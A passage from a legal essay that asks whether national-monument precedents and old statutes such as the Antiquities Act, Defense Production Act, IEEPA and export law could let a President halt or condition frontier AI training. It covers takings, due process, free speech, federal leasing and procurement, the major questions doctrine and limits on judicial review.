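The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the injunction in *Cappaert v. United States* (1976). The Court explained that when the government reserves land for a purpose, it also reserves as much unclaimed water as that purpose requires. Under Nevada law, the first person to put water to use gains the right to keep using it. Nobody at the ranch had used any water before 1952, so the government's right was older. A state official had approved the Cappaerts' plans partly because developing the ranch was in the public interest, but the Court refused to weigh the ranch's value against the fish.

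*Cappaert* appeals to defenders of AI restrictions because a presidential proclamation about 40 acres of federal land led, two decades later, to limits on a private business's lawful activity on its own property. The Court did not weigh the value of the business against that of the fish. Defenders could argue that training a model that might attack federal computers can harm a protected federal interest from a distance, just as pumping water can.

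In *Cappaert v. United States*, the government won because it had an older right to the water that the Cappaerts were pumping. It has no comparable right to a company's chips, electricity or model weights. A President could not create one by proclamation, since the reservation in that case covered only water that nobody yet had a right to use.

The injunction was also narrow, and the Supreme Court approved it because it limited pumping only as much as the pupfish needed. The Court stressed that the family could keep pumping and that the evidence concerned only wells within two and a half miles, although the aquifer lay under 4,500 square miles. The government had years of measurements linking the wells to the falling water. For a model still in training, officials would usually have only a forecast of harm and no agreed level for a limit.

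*Cappaert* could apply directly to a data center if a company built one near Devil's Hole and pumped groundwater to cool it. The government could ask a court to limit the pumping. The company could then bring in water from elsewhere or use a cooling system that needs less, and it could still train whatever model it liked.

### Land the government controls but does not own

The Antiquities Act covers land "owned or controlled" by the federal government, so a supporter of AI restrictions might argue that regulation is a form of control. A dispute over kelp off southern California shows a problem with that argument. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Channel Islands National Monument in 1938, and Truman extended it in 1949 to areas within one nautical mile of two islands. At that time the federal government controlled the surrounding seabed. In 1953 Congress gave the states the seabed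 near their coasts, and California later tried to lease kelp beds inside the monument's boundary.

In *United States v. California* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the state. Even if Truman had meant to include the seabed, the monument did not strengthen the federal claim to it. The Court explained that a reservation means "no more than that the land is shifted from one federal use" to another. Monument status therefore could not keep the seabed under federal ownership once Congress had given it away.

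The 1953 law preserved federal powers over the same waters for commerce, navigation, national defense and international affairs, so the government could regulate the area for those purposes without owning it. If regulatory power alone counted as control under the Antiquities Act, California's victory would have meant little. The power to regulate private AI companies must likewise come from statutes on commerce or defense, such as the Defense Production Act and the export laws.

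The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a broader view of control in *Massachusetts Lobstermen's Association v. Ross* (2019). President Obama had created a monument of about 5,000 square miles around underwater canyons and extinct volcanoes, some 130 miles southeast of Cape Cod. The monument lay in the Exclusive Economic Zone, the belt of ocean between 12 and 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States has rights over resources there but does not own the seabed as it owns a national forest. Fishing associations argued that the President could not create a monument there.

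The court first held that submerged land counts as "land", a point the Supreme Court had already settled. Chief Justice John Roberts later expressed doubt that so much seabed belongs in a monument, as Jurgens recounts in *The Antiquities Act* (2025). The fishing associations argued that "controlled" should mean something close to "owned" because the Act puts the two words side by side. The court answered that the Act separates them with "or", so the government can control land it does not own.

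It then gave three reasons why the government controls the zone. International law lets the United States manage the zone's resources and protect its environment. President Reagan's 1983 proclamation claiming the zone and several acts of Congress on fishing, drilling and marine sanctuaries give the government further authority under domestic law. No other government or private owner has comparable authority there.

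This reasoning offers a more ambitious argument for AI restrictions, that a President might be able to claim authority over frontier AI and let successors build on that claim. In 1978, a federal appeals court decided that a shipwreck on the continental shelf, beyond territorial waters, was not on federally controlled land. The D.C. Circuit did not follow that decision because it predated Reagan's proclamation, so one President's claim of authority helped a later President create a monument.

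Reagan's claim followed international law and displaced no private owner, but a claim over data centers would displace the companies that own them, and states also have authority over the data centers within their borders. The fishing associations had warned that a broad reading of "controlled" would put state and private land at risk. The D.C. Circuit replied that states and private owners have "competing authority" over such land, which weakens any federal claim to control it. The court that gave "controlled" its widest meaning therefore rejected the extension that an AI restriction would need.

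### Compensation and a fair hearing

Even if a statute covers a private AI developer, the developer can bring constitutional claims that the government does not face over its own property interest in federal land. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and an AI company's whole business consists of private property. The Congressional Research Service notes that people with leases or other rights on monument land could also seek compensation if a proclamation did not respect those rights, but most recent proclamations do.

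Courts are nonetheless reluctant to order payment for a temporary halt. In 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, closed gold mines it considered nonessential because it wanted their equipment and skilled miners for more important work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the owners compensation because it had not occupied or used the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

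A 90-day halt to a training run looks more like these cases than like a seizure. The company would keep its chips and its unfinished model, though it could argue that a three-month delay destroys much of the model's value because the industry moves so fast. Courts usually weigh such a loss against the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

If officials took a copy of the weights for government use, the company would have a stronger takings claim. The Supreme Court treated confidential business data as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it required payment when the government took part of farmers' raisin crops. Courts normally award money for a taking rather than ordering the government to stop, so a successful claim would make an AI restriction more expensive without necessarily preventing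 it.

Due process, the right to fair procedure before losing property, can be a more immediate obstacle. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence to Ralls and let the company respond, even though the order concerned national security. An AI developer could ask for the same chance to challenge the test results used to justify a halt.

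The government would not always have to hold a hearing before restricting a company. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once, with a prompt hearing afterward. If a statute authorized it, the government could likewise order an urgent halt to a training run and hold a hearing promptly afterward.

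### Are model weights speech?

A free-speech claim could block a restriction whether or not the government offered to pay. The leading cases arose from export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government said he needed a license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding.

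In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption controls were valid, and noted that national security could still justify some limits.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) helps the government more. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order to take the program down, because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. Such a rule must serve a substantial government interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary, which is a far easier test to meet than the one for laws that target ideas.

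The *Corley* approach fits model weights better than the approach in the encryption cases does. People write and read source code, whereas training produces billions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument. A developer can reply that those numbers reflect choices about how a model should respond, and that the model's output is ordinary text. That reply is more persuasive against a rule restricting what a model may say about politics than against a rule restricting a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

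Courts have only begun to apply these ideas to AI. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in a lawsuit by a mother who blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide. Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. Her ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

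The strength of a developer's speech claim would depend on the kind of restriction. The claim would be strongest against a ban on publishing weights for anyone to download, since the First Amendment protects publication most directly. A developer challenging a halt to training would have to argue that stopping a model's production also stops later speech. The Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), when it struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, while a safety rule would depend on what a model could do. The halt would probably survive a speech challenge if officials could show that the danger was specific and their response was limited.

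### Leasing federal land to AI companies

The government's power over AI companies most resembles its power over national monuments when a company wants to build on federal land, because the government can set conditions before it signs a lease. President Biden tried this in Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites that private companies could lease to build their own frontier AI data centers. Applicants would have to describe the training they planned to do there.

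The order's main aim was to get data centers built quickly, with full operation by the end of 2027. It also directed the departments, as far as their legal powers allowed, to write several safety and security conditions into the leases:

- Companies would have to follow federal standards for physical security and cybersecurity, including protection of model weights.
- They would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to support research and evaluations of national security and other significant risks.
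- They would have to report who was investing in the project, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- They would have to work with the government on regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and offer it access to the models for security work.

Other terms required companies to match the data center's power use hour by hour with new clean electricity and to pay fair market value for the land.

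The evaluation agreement was unusually broad. It covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the federal site, including one trained in a private data center and later run there. But the order set no standard that a model had to pass, and the listed terms did not let the government stop training or delay a release if an evaluation found a serious danger.

A future lease could include that power. The laws on leasing military and Energy Department land let officials set terms they think serve national security or the public interest. A clause could suspend any training run on the site for 90 days if the model failed an agreed test. Of the options for restricting training, this is the most similar to a national monument, because the government would be deciding what happens on its own land. The company would have accepted the clause when it signed the lease, which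 would weaken most later claims for compensation.

Officials would need to include the clause from the start, because adding a restriction after a company has a lease could breach the contract or lead to a takings claim. Even with the clause, the company might be able to copy its unfinished model to a private data center and continue there.

Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept offering federal land. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, cites the leasing laws and calls for fast permits but contains no terms on evaluating models, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a trade-law website. Officials could still add such terms to individual leases.

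The planned sites are very large. In July 2026 the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear complex in South Carolina for a data center with two gigawatts of its own generating capacity (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). Plans for a $100 billion data center campus at a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky, followed later that month (Tamborrino, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, 2026). The Department of Energy estimates that construction will create about 8,000 jobs (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

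Lease terms at such sites could eventually cover a substantial amount of frontier training. But in the summer of 2026, both projects were still plans, and companies were training their models mainly in private data centers. The campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, for example, is on private land. A developer that dislikes the terms of a federal lease can build elsewhere if it can find enough land and electricity.

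### Buying AI for the government

Procurement conditions can cover a model trained anywhere, because the conditions depend on a sale to the government, not on location. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That month Trump also signed an order requiring new federal contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A contract could also require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before delivering it.

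Such a condition is easiest to defend when it concerns the product the government is buying. A President might go further and refuse to buy from any company that trains a very large model without outside testing, even if the government never uses that model. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets Presidents set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit relied on it to uphold President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors. But in 2022 and 2023 several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's attempt to use the same law to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. A testing rule for every model a contractor makes would face the same objection, that it regulates the company rather than the purchase.

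Free speech protections also limit procurement power. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials then labeled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. The government wanted fewer restrictions on AI in that dispute, but a President who used contracts to demand more restrictions would face the same limit on punishing a company for its views.

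Procurement conditions could bind most of the leading American developers, but only while they want federal business. A $200 million contract is small compared with the cost of building frontier data centers. A company could give up the contract to avoid a long delay in releasing its main product, though it would probably accept a few weeks of testing to keep the government as a customer. Conditions on contracts and land use would not bind developers that sell nothing to the government and use no federal land.

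## How far general words in an old statute can be stretched

The Antiquities Act's phrase "objects of historic or scientific interest" now covers everything from a 160-acre site in New Mexico to an undersea ecosystem about the size of Connecticut. Restricting frontier AI under existing law would require reading other old words, such as "allocate" and "national defense", just as broadly. But Presidents began reading the Antiquities Act broadly almost as soon as it became law, whereas most of the readings an AI restriction would need are new.

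### A mining claim at the Grand Canyon

On January 11, 1908, nineteen months after signing the Antiquities Act, Theodore Roosevelt proclaimed 818,560 acres of the Grand Canyon a national monument. He relied on the Act's catch-all category, calling the canyon "an object of unusual scientific interest", because it was neither a historic landmark nor a ruin.

Ralph Cameron already had a mining claim there, called Cape Horn, which he had staked in 1902 on a strip of the south rim about 1,500 feet long and 600 feet wide. He had not found workable ore, but the strip lay beside the railroad terminal and the hotels, and it included the top of the trail that visitors took to the bottom. He and his associates ran a livery stable on it. Roosevelt's proclamation exempted valid mining claims, so the Interior Department held a hearing, found no adequate discovery of minerals and declared the claim void.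 Cameron stayed, and the government sued to remove him.

Cameron's lawyers also argued that Roosevelt had no authority to create the monument. In *Cameron v. United States* (1920), the Supreme Court rejected that argument in one paragraph. Justice Willis Van Devanter quoted the statute and the proclamation, then observed that the canyon was more than a mile deep, had attracted explorers and scientists, and was an unequaled place to study geology. Most of the opinion concerned the mining claim.

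Van Devanter did not define "object" or ask whether Congress had only ruins in mind. *Cameron* settles that a huge natural feature can be an object of scientific interest, but because the opinion does not mention the smallest-area requirement, it gives no guidance on how much land a President may reserve around one.

### From rocks to ecosystems

Most of the earliest monuments were small. The National Park Service's *Report on Sullys Hill Park, Casa Grande Ruin* lists the first, Devils Tower in Wyoming, at 1,152 acres, El Morro in New Mexico at 160 and Tumacacori in Arizona at 10. The Grand Canyon monument was about 700 times the size of Devils Tower.

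Later Presidents applied the catch-all to wildlife and water as well as rock. Government lawyers trace the protection of ecosystems to a 1909 proclamation, and Presidents have included submerged land in monuments since 1935. In 1976, the Supreme Court accepted the pool at Devil's Hole and its pupfish as objects under the Act. Two years later, President Carter proclaimed monuments covering about 56 million acres of Alaska, and mining companies sued.

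In that case, *Anaconda Copper Co. v. Andrus*, a federal court in Alaska held that plant, animal and fish life could qualify. The judge relied partly on long presidential practice and on the fact that Congress had not amended the Act in response. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also remarked that no court had yet defined the outer limits of the power. In 2005 the Supreme Court suggested that an ecosystem could qualify too, though Justice Antonin Scalia dismissed the passage as a "dictal feint", meaning a comment the Court did not need to make to decide the case.

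This history gives a President a good argument. The Act's text is short and general. The President who signed the Act adopted the broad reading within two years, the Supreme Court accepted that reading twelve years later, and many later Presidents have relied on it. No court has struck down a monument because of its size or the objects it protects.

The early date is the most valuable part of that record. People who read a law soon after its enactment know what problem it addressed and how others understood its words. Congress also had a chance to object before anyone depended on the reading. Later practice is weaker evidence, because each President had an interest in keeping the power broad.

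### The Chief Justice's doubts

The fishing associations that challenged the Atlantic marine monument lost in the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in March 2021. In a statement accompanying that decision, *Massachusetts Lobstermen's Association v. Raimondo*, Chief Justice Roberts (2021) wrote that the Antiquities Act had become a power "without any discernible limit".

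Roberts pointed out that Presidents had created five marine monuments since 2006 whose combined area exceeded that of all other American monuments. Other ways of protecting the same places have far stricter requirements. The Commerce Department, for example, can create a marine sanctuary only after extensive consultation and findings on 12 criteria. The smallest-area requirement troubled Roberts most. An ecosystem has no clear edge, so if it is the protected object, it is hard to say what the smallest area around it would be.

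No other Justice joined Roberts's statement, and it has no legal force. An NRDC lawyer called it a "solo statement" in *High Court Refuses Case on President's Power to Create Monuments* and noted that the challenge had failed at every level of the federal courts. Roberts agreed that the Court should not take the case, partly because the fishing associations had proposed no standard for measuring the smallest area. But 113 years after the Grand Canyon proclamation, he was still ready to reconsider how far the Act reaches, so a President who relies on a much newer reading of another statute should expect less patience from judges.

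In *Bringing the Antiquities Act Into the Modern Age*, an essay in the George Mason Law Review Forum, the law professor Chad Squitieri took up the invitation by proposing how courts could set limits. He starts with ordinary meaning, using an invented law that lets the President declare "historical chocolate candies" official national snacks. The President could choose between Snickers and Reese's but could not choose iceberg lettuce. Similarly, he argues, the Antiquities Act lets the President decide which historic landmarks to protect, but not what "historic landmark" means. Squitieri then discusses a newer rule that is a greater obstacle to any President who reads a statute ambitiously.

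### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine is the Supreme Court's rule that the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political importance. The Court first used that name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the agency to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". Under President Obama, the agency decided that the best system included shifting the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court ruled 6–3 that the agency lacked the power to set limits on that basis, as Coleman (2022) explains in *Supreme Court Holds EPA Can't Cap Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Power Plants*.

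A court applying the doctrine first asks whether the claimed power is extraordinary, given its history, its breadth and its economic and political significance. If it is, a plausible reading of the text is not enough, and the government must show "clear congressional authorization". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Major Questions Doctrine*, the majority reasoned that Congress rarely grants extraordinary power through vague or modest language. A nationwide shift away from coal is arguably a "system", but the word was too vague to count as clear authorization. In 2023 the Court used the same approach to block President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt.

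The Justices who accept the doctrine disagree about its purpose. Justice Neil Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's constitutional role by requiring Congress to speak clearly before the executive can use an extraordinary power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thinks it reflects common sense about how people give instructions. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. A road trip to an amusement park would fit those words, but most people would expect the parent to have mentioned it first.

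Squitieri tests the marine monuments against four clues that Gorsuch proposed for deciding whether authorization is clear. Two count against the President, because Congress later passed more specific laws on ocean sanctuaries and the 1906 Act responded to the looting of ruins. Squitieri thinks the clue about expertise could favor either side. He concedes that the fourth, past interpretation, may be the best argument for presidential power, because Presidents have made large claims under the Act for so long. Barrett's babysitter analogy supports that argument, since Presidents began making such claims soon after the Act passed and Congress left the power in place.

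Most monuments are also probably not important enough to trigger the doctrine. Squitieri cites about $1 billion a year in income from commercial fishing nationwide, and one monument affects only a fraction of that. The Court's cases have usually involved tens or hundreds of billions. Squitieri also acknowledges that limits on delegation may be looser for federal property. Neither point would help a President who stopped the largest AI companies from training new models, since that would affect far more money and would not concern federal land.

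### The tariff case

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law, to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The statute allows the president to "regulate" the "importation" of goods, and Trump argued that a tariff is one way to do that. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the tariffs were unlawful. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

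All six Justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA lists many powers, such as to block, prohibit and regulate, but does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

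Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts stressed that Presidents had used IEEPA regularly for almost fifty years, but never for tariffs. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the government lost without it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented. He accepted the doctrine but thought IEEPA authorized tariffs clearly enough to satisfy it.

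The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, observed that four separate opinions embraced the doctrine in different ways, while The Regulatory Review concluded that it now looks "more tenuous". The split does little to help a President with a new reading of an old law, because Kagan, who rejected the doctrine, still asked whether any earlier President had found the claimed power in the statute and whether Congress normally grants such powers. Gorsuch teased her for applying the doctrine under another name. She replied that she was not a convert, but they had asked many of the same questions and reached the same result.

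*Learning Resources* also makes it harder to argue that Presidents are exempt from the major questions doctrine. Three federal appeals courts had already applied the doctrine to President Biden's vaccination rule for contractors. The Ninth Circuit had disagreed, reasoning that a President answers to voters in a way that agencies do not, but it later withdrew that decision. Roberts then applied the doctrine to a President's own orders, and Kavanaugh did not claim that Presidents as such are exempt. Under Roberts's approach, a President could not avoid the doctrine by signing an AI restriction personally instead of leaving it to the Commerce Department.

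### The end of deference to agencies

Until 2024, *Chevron* (1984) also required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when they would have read it differently. The Commerce Department could have argued that "technology" in export law is ambiguous, that treating a model's answers as technology is reasonable, and that the judge should therefore accept that reading.

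The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it. Congress can also expressly leave a decision to an agency, within limits that courts enforce.

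*Loper Bright* has gaps that could matter for AI. Squitieri notes that the decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which does not cover the President, so it may not apply to proclamations. The Export Control Reform Act likewise exempts decisions made under it from the APA's judicial review provisions. But these gaps do not restore *Chevron* deference. The majority in *Learning Resources* gave no special weight to Trump's reading of IEEPA, although he had acted as President and cited a national emergency.

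Courts defer more to the government's judgments about facts than to its reading of a statute's words. A court might readily accept an official's judgment that a model can help foreign spies break into a power grid, but decide for itself whether letting a foreigner use that model over the internet counts as an "export".

### New readings for AI

The table compares how long each statute had been in force before the executive first read it in the disputed way.

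| Reading | Law passed | First used this way | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A canyon is an "object of scientific interest" | 1906 | 1908 | 2 years | Upheld in 1920 |
| "Regulate" imports includes tariffs (IEEPA) | 1977 | 2025 | 48 years | Rejected in 2026 |
| Industry surveys include reports on frontier AI training (Defense Production Act) | 1950 | 2023 | 73 years | Revoked before any ruling |
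| Export controls cover foreign access to a frontier model (Export Control Reform Act) | 2018 | 2026 | 8 years | Challenged by a customer |
| "Allocate" includes halting a training run (Defense Production Act) | 1950 | Never | At least 76 years | Untested |

A long gap between a statute's enactment and a new use of it does not by itself defeat the reading. Congress uses general words partly so that a law will cover things nobody has invented yet. A data center is a "facility" under the Defense Production Act, even though no one had seen a data center in 1950. It matters more whether the executive is using a familiar power on a new thing or claiming a new kind of power. Presidents who extended the Antiquities Act from ruins to canyons and reefs were still reserving federal land. Trump's IEEPA tariffs fell on ordinary imports, but the majority in *Learning Resources* called taxing them "different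 in kind, not degree" from the powers that the statute lists.

By that measure, the 2023 reporting duty is the easiest to defend, since it extended a familiar kind of industry survey. A court might decide that such a modest duty does not raise a major question.

A license requirement for sending model weights abroad also has a good claim to fall under the 2018 export law, which required the executive branch to identify and control emerging technologies essential to national security. In November 2018, three months after the law was enacted, the Commerce Department published a list of candidates that included artificial intelligence and named neural networks. This is the closest AI law comes to Roosevelt's early reading of the Antiquities Act, although the list appeared in a notice asking for comments, which is weaker than a proclamation. The notice does not support extending the requirement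 to remote access, given the department's earlier advice to cloud companies.

Halting a training run under the Defense Production Act would be a new kind of power, because it would leave a facility idle instead of assigning it to defense work. A defender could cite the 1976 case *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin*, in which the Supreme Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that allowed the President to take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. In *Learning Resources*, the majority distinguished IEEPA from that law partly because IEEPA lacks such sweeping language. The Defense Production Act contains such language, since it lets the President allocate as he deems "necessary or appropriate".

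This is the defender's best textual argument, but it probably fails. The phrase gives the President wide discretion over how to allocate, but it does not change what "allocate" means. The oil law also referred expressly to duties in the same section, which made fees a natural part of the scheme. The Defense Production Act has no comparable reference to stopping private research because its results may be dangerous.

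The Supreme Court rejected the argument that tobacco was dangerous enough to justify a generous reading of an old statute, and a defender might make a similar argument about frontier AI. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed power over cigarettes under a 1938 law on "drugs" and "devices", after saying for decades that it had no such power. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Justices accepted that smoking was perhaps the country's most serious public health problem but ruled against the agency. Congress did not grant the authority until 2009. A nine-year wait would defeat the purpose of an urgent AI restriction. That is a serious objection to the Court's approach, but not a reason to expect a different ruling.

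### Are national-security laws different?

A President could reply that courts read national-security laws more generously than environmental or health laws. Kavanaugh's dissent in the tariff case makes this argument most fully, noting that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. On this view, threats from abroad change quickly, so Congress deliberately writes such laws in broad terms and expects Presidents to use them flexibly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized "necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court still read those words to let the President detain enemy fighters, because detention is a normal part of war.

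Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to exempt either emergency laws or the tariffs from the doctrine. Roberts repeated Justice Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But his reasoning on foreign affairs was narrower. The government had conceded that a President has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and Roberts left open what the rule should be for other powers that affect foreign relations.

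Gorsuch conceded more to the President. He wrote that the doctrine may have less force where a statute overlaps with powers that the Constitution gives the President directly, such as command of the armed forces. But he would not extend that to every law with a foreign policy purpose. He pointed out that the Court had applied the doctrine to climate change, which has consequences around the world. The same reasoning would apply if a President argued that an AI restriction is a foreign affairs matter because a dangerous model could harm people everywhere.

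Judging by the votes in the February 2026 tariff case, a restriction on exporting AI to foreign militaries might escape the major questions doctrine. Six Justices might not apply it: Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not demand special clarity in any field, and Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not demand it in foreign affairs. They would still have to find the power in the statute by ordinary reading, and the two groups disagreed on that question over tariffs. The 2018 export control law gives them adequate text for requiring a license to send weights abroad.

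An older case, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), supports such a license. The Court upheld President Franklin Roosevelt's ban on selling arms to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Kavanaugh cites the case to show that Congress may delegate broadly in foreign affairs. Gorsuch answers that Congress had named one class of goods and two countries, and had required a finding that the ban might help restore peace. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic covered foreign nationals of every country, so it fits Kavanaugh's account of the case much better than Gorsuch's.

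Courts have less reason to read an old statute broadly when the government uses it to halt training inside the United States. Kavanaugh relied on Jackson's distinction in the steel case between internal and external affairs, and an American company training a model in an American data center is mostly an internal matter. The government could point to foreign spies trying to steal the weights, but that threat would more naturally justify security rules than a halt.

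## What courts will review

A President's doubtful reading of a statute can still take effect if nobody can get a court to review it. The fourth premise, that courts will defer, rests on the monuments' unbroken record in court. In some cases judges examined a monument and upheld it, as the Supreme Court did with the Grand Canyon. Much of the rest of the record comes from rules that make it hard to sue over a President's own acts. Those rules protect agencies much less, and agencies would have to carry out most AI restrictions.

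### Suing over a President's own act

The first obstacle comes from a lawsuit over the 1990 census. The Commerce Department had assigned about 900,000 federal employees stationed overseas, most of them in the military, to their home states. As a result, Massachusetts lost a House seat to Washington State and sued under the APA, arguing that the method was arbitrary.

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected Massachusetts's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people challenge an agency's final action. The Commerce Secretary's census report was not final, because the President still had to send the figures to Congress and could order changes first. The President's action was final, but the Court held that he is not an agency. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that courts could not review a President's decisions under the APA unless Congress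 expressly allowed it. The Court did review Massachusetts's constitutional claims, but rejected them.

*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) added a second obstacle. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission listed military bases to close, and the President could approve or reject the list only as a whole. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had ignored the law's procedures. The Court held that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It assumed that courts could review some claims that a President had broken a statute, but held that they could not review this one because the law did not limit the President's reasons for approving the list.

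That leaves ultra vires review, in which a court examines whether an official exceeded the power a statute gives. Sovereign immunity normally prevents anyone from suing the government without its consent, but it does not cover an official who acts outside the statute, because that official is not acting for the government. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), however, the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". A plaintiff who brings one against an agency must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Judges disagree about whether the same strict test applies to claims against a President.

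### Two kinds of question about a monument

The D.C. Circuit set out how courts review monument proclamations in two 2002 decisions about President Clinton's monuments. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Bush*, a property-rights group challenged six western monuments. The court distinguished *Dalton* because the Antiquities Act, unlike the base-closure law, places limits on the President that a judge can identify. The foundation still lost, because each proclamation named objects and referred to the smallest-area requirement, and the foundation had alleged no facts showing that Clinton had exceeded his authority.

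In *Tulare County v. Bush*, a California county challenged the Giant Sequoia monument, which covers about 328,000 acres. The county argued that the proclamation did not describe its objects clearly enough, but the court read the proclamation and disagreed. The county also argued that the monument was too big because the sequoia groves filled only a small part of it. The court rejected that argument because the county had not identified which land President Clinton should have left out.

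A judge can therefore settle some questions from the proclamation alone, such as whether it names objects that can qualify. A plaintiff who claims that the monument takes in too much land must allege specific facts, which the fishing associations in the Atlantic monument case also failed to do. An AI developer could meet this requirement more easily than a county can, because it has its own test results and security records and could use them to explain in detail why an official was wrong to call its model dangerous.

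A plaintiff who makes specific allegations may get into court and still lose. In *Wyoming v. Franke* (1945), a federal judge heard evidence about the Jackson Hole monument but asked only whether the President had substantial evidence to act on, and left any further complaint to Congress. No court has decided whether a monument is larger than the Act allows, according to the Congressional Research Service.

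### Garfield County v. Trump

A case about two monuments in Utah could produce the first such decision. President Clinton reserved 1.7 million acres for Grand Staircase-Escalante in 1996, and President Obama reserved 1.35 million for Bears Ears in 2016. President Trump cut the two to a combined 1.11 million acres in 2017. In October 2021 President Biden restored and enlarged them to 3.23 million acres, naming more than 500 objects. These ranged from specific objects, such as the Citadel cliff dwelling and a balancing rock near the town of Mexican Hat, to much more general ones, including boulders, mule deer, minnows and shrubs.

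Utah and two of its counties sued, as did several individuals and an off-road vehicle group. They argued that only nine of the objects qualified and that the reserved land, twice the size of Delaware, was far more than those objects needed. A federal judge in Utah dismissed the suits in 2023. The judge said that the plaintiffs were accusing Biden of misusing a power he admittedly had, and that this was not enough for an ultra vires claim. The judge added that no appeals court had explained how to apply the smallest-area requirement.

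On June 23, 2026, the Tenth Circuit revived Utah's case by 2–1. Writing for the majority, Judge Joel Carson reasoned that the Antiquities Act lets the President choose which historic or scientific objects to protect, while courts decide what counts as one. He compared it to an imagined law that lets the President, "in the President's discretion," protect cattle herds from slaughter. The President could choose which herds to protect, but could not protect a flock of sheep and then claim discretion to decide that sheep are cattle.

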